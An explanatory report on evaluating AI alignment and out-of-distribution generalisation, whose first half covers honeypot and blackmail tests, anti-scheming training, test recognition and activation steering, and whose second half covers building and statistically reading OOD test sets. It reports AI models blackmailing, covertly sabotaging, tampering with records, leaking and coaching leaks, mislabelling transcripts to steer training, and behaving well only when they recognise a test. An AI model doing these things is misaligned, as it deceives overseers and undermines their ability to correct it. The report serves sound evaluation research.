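6. Claude reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better.

The fourth step was partly meant to remove artefacts. The generated users often introduced themselves by name and gave far more background than real people do, and too many of the system prompts began with "You are". The researchers asked for shorter, less organised messages.

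Leaving out this step raised the misalignment rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error, while leaving out the last step raised it to 19%. The researchers say the last step reduces the rate 19-fold, which puts the rate for the full method at about 1%.

Training on an unfamiliar type of dilemma was not enough by itself. Without the rewriting, training on the advice conversations was barely better than no extra training, and worse than training on the first set of similar dilemmas. The quality of the responses affected the honeypot score more than the choice of dilemma did. That choice mattered more on the broader assessment, where the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues show this result only as a chart, and it comes from an older version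 of the assessment.

Claude wrote both kinds of training data, so this comparison is between narrow and broad synthetic data and doesn't test synthetic data against real conversations. The advice data also wasn't entirely independent of the honeypots, because the instructions for generating it included a summary of the behaviour the researchers were worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers also used the honeypots to compare many variants of their datasets, which may make the best variant's honeypot score slightly too favourable. The broader assessment is less exposed to this problem.

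### Documents and stories

Some of the training data was even less like the test. The researchers generated articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail.

To limit repetition, Claude listed about a hundred types of document and split these into several thousand subtypes before writing the documents. The prompt also banned common names such as Chen, Smith and Sarah.

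A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This was a separate experiment with a different starting point, so the 19% can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter. They wrote many to portray good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

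The improvement also persisted through later training. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout.

### What happened in released models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to those in its honeypot suite. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from the suite on Sonnet 4.5, and the model acted deceptively in only two of them.

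However, in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, according to Kutasov and colleagues. This matches the experiments in which all the models started from Sonnet 4 and only the additional data varied. It is weaker evidence than those experiments, because the released models differ in many other ways and the researchers give no figures for the comparison.

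Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation, so the evaluation can no longer distinguish between them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new simulated workplaces. They tested models from six developers, including several Claude models that had passed the blackmail evaluation. The table gives results for three scenarios, with 20 runs per model.

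| Scenario | Failure counted | Claude models | Highest among other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI lab is about to run an experiment that the model objects to | Secretly changing the work | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| A company founder hides a payment to himself from investors | Tampering with company records | 0 to 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) |
| An AI lab publishes a misleading safety result | Leaking confidential information | 0 to 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 (several) |

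The counts leave out some worrying behaviour. In the first scenario, Claude models interfered with the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, but told the team. In the third, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and helped her word a post that would raise the matter with other labs. The researchers had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching automatically.

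Claude models failed most clearly in a simpler labelling experiment, in which a model had to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". According to the prompt, transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

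Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62–86% of calls. Some wrote that the honest label would train future models to obey harmful requests. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the prompt to say that the label "compliant" would be used to discourage behaviour, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, and Claude Mythos Preview's fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. Only the stated use of the label had changed, so the models can't simply have misread the transcripts.

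A stricter definition of compliance cut the errors to 7–23%, partly because several models refused to give a label, which the researchers regard as acceptable. But when the researchers added an explicit option to decline, some Claude models still gave the wrong label, in up to 26.7% of calls.

The blackmail scenario could hardly have revealed this problem, because a model that always does what it considers ethical and a model that never deceives the people it works for would both refuse to blackmail Kyle. In the labelling task, the two rules lead to different answers. The study does not show that Anthropic's ethical training caused the wrong labels, since the researchers did not compare models with and without it.

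These results are also weak evidence of how often such failures would occur in use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, which makes comparisons between developers unreliable. For the labelling task, they picked refusals based on values that Claude models tend to hold strongly. They also left Sonnet 4.5 out of these tests, so the study can't show whether its narrower training made it more vulnerable than later models.

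### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, planned an out-of-distribution test from the start. They wanted to reduce covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules prohibited covert and deceptive actions and explained what to do when that prohibition conflicted with another goal.

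Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes training scenarios that covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The researchers then used 26 other evaluations, which included different kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberately underperforming on a test, and settings ranging from software engineering to corporate offices and game theory problems.

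| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Training on a narrow set of scenarios led to a large improvement on quite different ones, unlike Anthropic's training on dilemmas similar to its honeypots. The explicit rules are one possible explanation, which would fit Anthropic's finding that reasons matter. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models, training methods and tests.

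The remaining failures were rare but serious. Models sometimes acted covertly without considering the rules, and sometimes did so despite considering them. In a few cases, a model invented a principle or badly misrepresented an existing one. After further training on skills such as coding, o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and it began to treat the rules as slightly less binding.

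In a harder test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the same anti-scheming training. The training mostly suppressed the goal, but further probing still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it. Apollo Research notes that the model was not trying to resist the training. Such resistance might make a hidden goal harder to remove.

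### When a model recognises a test

A model that rarely misbehaves in a test may be well aligned, or it may be behaving well because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research varied whether o3 reasoned about being evaluated and found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely.

The increase in explicit mentions is too small to account for the whole improvement. For o3, mentions rose by 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so even if every additional mention had prevented a covert action, most of the drop would still be unexplained. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and these figures don't measure how often that happens.

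A model can use this kind of recognition as a shortcut. In the similar dilemmas that Anthropic used for training, the scenario was always invented and the right response was always to resist temptation. A model could therefore learn to behave well whenever a situation looks invented, and no training example would contradict that rule. The model would pass the honeypots, which also look invented, but the rule would not help it behave well in a real dilemma.

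Anthropic doesn't claim that Sonnet 4.5 learned this rule, but some of its findings suggest that it may have. During training, Sonnet 4.5 wrote comments such as "This is a test of whether I will: Falsify financial documents". Anthropic expects that the model's tendency to mention tests is related to safety training that was expanded to cover behaviours like those in the tests. But other training can have the same effect. In an OpenAI reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.0% of samples early in the run to 20.6% late in it.

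To measure how much Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, Anthropic tried to suppress that recognition. Researchers identified directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent this recognition, for instance by subtracting the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about a test. They then pushed the activations the opposite way while the model responded to a honeypot. The table shows the results for three sets of scenarios, and its last column gives the highest rate for any direction they tried.

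| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | about 11% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | over 40% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | not stated | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests undid most of its improvement over Sonnet 4 in the worst case. On research sabotage, suppression undid very little of the improvement, even though the model had mentioned a test every time. In a later experiment on the original blackmail scenario, suppression raised the model's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Test recognition therefore explains part of the model's good record, but how much depends heavily on the scenario.

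Pushing the activations in ten random directions caused no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. But a direction that represents tests may also partly represent ethics, and suppressing it would then weaken both. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for misbehaving models. Anthropic suggests the change may have damaged its reasoning. The highest rates also overstate the typical effect, since most directions produced rates between 0% and 5%.

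Anthropic decided not to publish full results from its honeypot suite for Haiku 4.5. The model often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic says in the system card, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. This is a reason to be cautious about the perfect score on its blackmail test that Anthropic later reported for the model.

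The problem has grown since then. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier ones that it is being evaluated, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes evaluations from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Developers testing their own models

Most of the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which chose the training data, wrote the honeypots and ran the broader assessment. Claude models also did much of the auditing and scoring. This is a reason for caution, because Claude judges in the labelling experiment sometimes gave false labels to protect behaviour they approved of. The problem may be much smaller in ordinary assessments, where the judge isn't normally told that its verdict will be used to train such behaviour away.

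Two outside organisations tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5 at short notice, and Anthropic published their findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. The model also mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of its outputs, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4, although it was no better than earlier models at telling tests from real use when asked directly. The institute's tests were not fully independent, because they were based partly on Anthropic's auditing tool and blackmail scenario. Apollo Research found no strategic deception in its tests, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models, but could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised the tests.

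The number of prompts can also make a test look broader than it is. The 52,000 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 came from a small number of hand-built settings, and Anthropic described the suite it used for Haiku 4.5 as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Using many variants gives a precise measure of a model's behaviour in those scenarios, but the model could still behave differently in a new one. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's score of 0% applies to their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation.

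## How to build such a test and read its result

The bank in the earlier example trains a classifier on complaints generated from a template. The classifier scores 95% on held-out synthetic messages, and the bank wants to know whether the classifier has learned to recognise complaints or only the template's patterns.

### Building the test set

The bank can start with the generator, searching its templates and prompts for anything likely to repeat, since a word from a prompt can turn up thousands of times in the output. It can also compare word counts in the synthetic messages with those in a few hundred real ones. Finally, it can train a simple classifier on a fragment of each message, such as the opening word, and check whether the fragment alone predicts the label.

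*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes experiments with two kinds of planted artefact, and both are worth looking for. The first is an irrelevant feature that accompanies the right answers, such as a date that appears in 90% of them. The second is data that covers too narrow a range, such as maths problems whose correct answers all lie between 1 and 5. The bank's "Unfortunately" is an artefact of the first kind, and a template that never produces more than 60 words would be one of the second.

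The list will probably be too long to test in full. The regularities most worth testing are those that predict the label in the synthetic data but are unlikely to do so in real mail. A greeting that opens every message is less worth testing, because it can't help a model guess the label.

The bank then needs inputs that break the chosen regularity. For "Unfortunately", these are complaints without the word and harmless messages with it, such as "Unfortunately I'll be abroad next week, so please send my new card to my office." Each should have a copy that differs only in whether it contains the word. If the classifier gets one version right and the other wrong, the word caused the difference.

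People should label every message without seeing the intended answer. If they disagree about a message, the bank can put it in a separate group instead of throwing it away, because real customers will also send ambiguous messages. Software can't replace human labelling. Some methods estimate a model's performance on new inputs without labels, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that they fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation, which is the kind of data that a test for artefacts contains.

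Finally, the set has to stay private, or it will end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, their new arithmetic test, and promised to release it in June 2025 or once three open models of different lineages reached 95%, whichever came first. They still had to send the questions to companies whose models run only on company servers. In case those leaked, they held back a few more problems that had passed every check.

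### Five ways to make the inputs

A tester can break with the training data in several ways, and each leaves something open.

| Construction | Earlier case | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel set | GSM1k's new arithmetic problems | Whether a score depends on the particular old questions | Shortcuts that work on all questions of that kind |
| Diagnostic set | HANS, for sentence inference | Whether a model follows one named shortcut | Any other shortcut |
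| Held-out category | IFBench's new constraints | Whether a skill extends to unfamiliar kinds of input | How much of the gap comes from harder inputs |
| Real inputs | The 1,000 CAPTCHAs from two websites | How large the loss is where people will use the model | Which artefact caused it |
| Altered inputs | Facts in another relation's sentence template | The effect of one change with the rest held fixed | Whether the model will cope with real inputs |

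The last limitation is easy to underestimate. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, at most weakly predicted robustness to naturally different photographs. If the bank can use only two test sets, real messages and a diagnostic set make a good pair, because the real messages measure the loss and the diagnostic set tests a suspected cause.

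### A large gap without synthetic data

Even a carefully built parallel test set can produce a large gap for reasons unrelated to a generator. The best-known example is a re-creation of ImageNet's test set.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website ImageNet's creators had used. They chose pictures from a similar period and gave crowd workers the same labelling instructions. Classifiers from about a decade of research were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the much stronger ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%.

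The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both tests and ResNet-152 was 21st on both. A simple formula predicted most of the new scores:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues divide such a gap into three parts: the effect of tuning models to the old test, a systematic difference between the two sets of images, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point. If years of tuning to the old test had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one. They gained slightly more, as the slope of 1.11 shows. Tuning could still have widened the gap equally for every model, but a difference between the images is a more likely cause.

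A further experiment shows how small that difference can be. For each photograph, the researchers knew what share of crowd workers had picked it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool, each with a different rule for this share, and removed wrongly labelled images from all three.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change from the old test |
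|---|---|---|
| Match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest share in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A tester could therefore have reported a large drop, a small one or an improvement, for the same models and with correct labels throughout.

The matched set was also less well matched than it looked, because only about ten workers had judged each photograph and the shares were therefore noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the consequence with coins. Suppose someone has a pile of trick coins that always land heads and wants to match them with coins from a fair pile. They flip every fair coin ten times and keep the few that land heads every time. The two groups now have identical records, but about half of the fair coins will land tails on the next flip.

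The pool of new photographs probably contained more confusing images than ImageNet did, so some got high shares by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each photograph, the average share was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points in their comparison remained unexplained. A tester who matches two sets on a noisy measure should therefore measure both again with different people.

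### The excess drop

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity in many other pairs of tests, including satellite images and photographs of wildlife. They transformed the accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and its re-creation, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in the transformed scores on the re-creation. On several pairs of tests, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

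If all models drop together, the drop reveals more about the test than about any one model. A better sign of overfitting is a model that falls further than others with the same old score. Let β(x) be the new score expected of comparable models whose old score is x. Then

excess drop = β(old score) − new score.

The excess drop is the "effective robustness" of Taori and colleagues with the sign reversed. On the ImageNet line, a model that scores 80% on the old test should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 60%, the total drop is 20 points, but the excess drop is only 8.6 points.

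The excess drop is useful for diagnosis but not for choosing a model. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new inputs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses almost three times as much but is still slightly more accurate on the new inputs.

The comparison models should be trained on real messages, or at least on messages from other sources. If the bank's comparison models all learned from the same generator, they share its artefacts, so the line already includes the drop those artefacts cause, and the excess drop will be close to zero. The comparison group also needs enough models, across a range of old scores, because a line through three or four models can't support a claim about a few points.

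### When the line breaks

For some pairs of tests, no line reliably predicts a model's accuracy on one from its accuracy on the other. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The line also fit poorly for small photographs with added random noise, where it explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, the line explained 93%.

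A strong linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data can also mislead, because it may come from averaging over very different inputs. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each new test for inputs on which the models with higher familiar scores did worse. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

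A search this flexible might find such a subset by luck, so the researchers chose the images using one group of models and calculated the correlation on another. The correlation was weak on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't produce the reversal. The size of the reversed subset varied a great deal, and on a test of object recognition in sketches it was only 6% of the images. The method doesn't identify the shortcut, although the X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

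Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that one reason the line is so common is that many popular OOD tests never change the shortcut in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. The bank's test would have this problem if its "new" messages came from a different branch whose complaints also usually opened with "Unfortunately", because a model that read only the first word would stay on the line.

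Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. Generators sometimes mislabel the text they write, so a developer who trains on their output can't assume the correlation is positive. It is safer to plot the comparison models first, and to report separate scores for inputs where the suspected artefact agrees with the label and inputs where it disagrees.

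### Controls

Human solve rates are the usual check on difficulty. If people also do worse on the new inputs, the model's gap may have nothing to do with its training. But equal human scores don't prove that synthetic data caused the gap. According to Taori and colleagues, people classify the old and new ImageNet photographs about equally well, but the models, which were trained without any synthetic data, still scored more than ten points lower on the new ones.

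For this reason a tester also needs models that never saw the suspect data. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that other researchers had also re-created. The networks had not been trained on either version, so their training did not favour the old one. Their scores on the two versions were closer together than those of models trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the new one. The gap therefore seems to come partly from training on the old kind of photograph and partly from the new photographs being harder. With synthetic data, the cleanest equivalent is a second copy of the same network trained on real examples, like the ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

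Varying the amount of the artefact gives better evidence than a single comparison, as in the experiment that redrew aircraft photographs at increasing strengths. The bank could make "Unfortunately" agree with the label in 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of its training messages, retraining the classifier each time. If the classifier depends on the word, its score on the diagnostic set should fall as that percentage rises.

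Such an experiment should also measure accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, raising the share of training pictures with misleading cues from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Accuracy rose on new types of misleading picture but fell on ordinary pictures. The paper suggests that the models may have learned other shortcuts.

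Removing the artefact tests the explanation most directly. The bank can rewrite its messages so that the word appears equally often in both classes, keep the number of messages the same, and retrain. If the loss on real mail shrinks, the word was at least partly responsible. Scores can vary between training runs by chance, so the bank should repeat both versions several times. It could also try removing an unimportant word, to measure how much rewriting alone changes the score.

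A test that finds nothing also needs a control. The bank can plant an obvious artefact in the training data, train a model on that data, and confirm that the test catches the artefact. Zhang and Pavlick's deliberately biased sentence pairs served this purpose.

### How many inputs are enough

Chance alone can produce a gap. If a model scores p₁ on n₁ old questions and p₂ on n₂ new ones, the standard error of the gap is

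√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With GSM8k's 1,319 questions and GSM1k's 1,205, the interval for a model that solves about half of them is about 4 points either way. An observed gap of 8 points, the largest in that study, is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere between 4 and 12. The true value is probably in the lower part of that range, because the largest of many noisy gaps has usually had some help from chance.

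Edge cases take a lot of work to write, so sets of them tend to be small. With 100 cases and a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 points either way. If the tester splits the 100 cases into five types of 20, the interval for each type is about 22 points either way, which is too wide for most comparisons. Halving an interval takes four times as many cases.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance that it never fails in 300 independent trials is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 1%. A test with no failures in 300 trials is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about one in a hundred. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a quick approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

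The trials must be independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 versions of each of ten scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario. The tester then has ten trials instead of 300, and a perfect record is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% across new scenarios. The same applies to Anthropic's 52,000 honeypot prompts.

### Rephrasing the same questions

A tester can get a more precise result from the same number of questions by asking each one in both its original wording and a new one. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector). The researchers had language models rephrase about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but left the answer options unchanged.

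Their statistical test, McNemar's test, ignores questions that a model gets right both times or wrong both times. Let b be the number it gets right only in the original wording and c the number it gets right only in the new one. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions b is 60 and c is 40. The gap is only 2 points, but χ² is 4, which is just significant. Two separate sets of 1,000 questions would have an interval of more than 4 points either way, and the same gap would be lost in the noise.

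Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested 32 models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku rephrased the questions, 22 of the 27 open models did significantly worse, and the average relative drop in accuracy across all 27 was 2.15%. GPT-4o went from 83.88% to 81.46%, a loss of 2.4 points that the paper reports as a relative drop of 2.88%. A few of the results are inconsistent. For example, the paper reports a 12-point drop in accuracy for a model that answered only 222 fewer questions correctly, or 1.6 points.

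The researchers conclude that many models have overfitted to the wording of the benchmark. The drops are probably real for most models, since with 14,000 questions even a loss of 0.7 points was significant for one model. The cause is less certain, because a rephrased question can be worse than the original. In one question, "NOT a characteristic of bacteria" became "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms", which might also confuse a student. In another example, the rephrasing drops the word "reciprocal" and so changes the sum. Cohen-Inger and colleagues had a language model check every rephrasing for changes of meaning and reviewed about a fifth of them by hand, but these checks don't measure difficulty.

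They also report larger drops for larger and more accurate models, which they take as a sign that these models rely more on familiar phrasing. Part of the trend may arise because low scores have less room to fall. The smallest Llama model scored 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The two sets of rephrasings also don't amount to an experiment with increasing degrees of change. A DeepSeek model wrote the second set at a setting meant to produce stronger changes, but that set was closer to the original questions than the first set was, on an automatic measure of similarity, and caused a slightly smaller average drop (1.87%).

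A useful control would be to rephrase new, private questions in the same way. If models lose as much accuracy on those as on MMLU, the new wording is just harder. If they lose more on MMLU, they probably depend on its familiar wording, which they may have learned through contamination. To test for a generator's artefacts instead, the rephrasing has to remove a pattern known to come from the generator.

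### Two traps

If the model that wrote the training data is also asked for unusual test inputs, it will probably repeat many of the same patterns. This is the quickest way to get such inputs, and the bank might receive several hundred "complaints with unexpected wording" within minutes, but testing on them would be close to running another in-distribution test. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures passed an in-distribution test and failed on photographs.

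Asking the same model to write test inputs in a different style helps only a little, because its habits can survive rephrasing. A model from another company is better, but it may have similar habits if it learned from similar text. If one model labels both the training data and the test, a classifier can score well by copying that model's mistakes. The test should include some real or human-written inputs, scored separately.

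The other trap is to collect edge cases by keeping whatever one model got wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, selected from a large number of labelled downloads. When Taori and colleagues tested other classifiers on this set, the results did not follow the usual straight line. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and above that point accuracy rose steeply. The selection rule had built ResNet-50's weaknesses into the test, so a comparison with that network, or with others that make similar mistakes, would be unfair.

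A chatbot's answers vary between attempts, so prompts selected because it failed them once may not reveal a weakness. Suppose a model fails at random on 5% of 1,000 prompts. A tester who keeps the 50 failures has a set on which the model scored 0%, but it would score about 95% on a second attempt. Running each prompt several times before selecting it removes most of these chance failures. A tester who needs hard cases can select them with one group of models and leave that group out of the results. They can also add an equal number of cases chosen by a written rule that doesn't depend on any model's answers.
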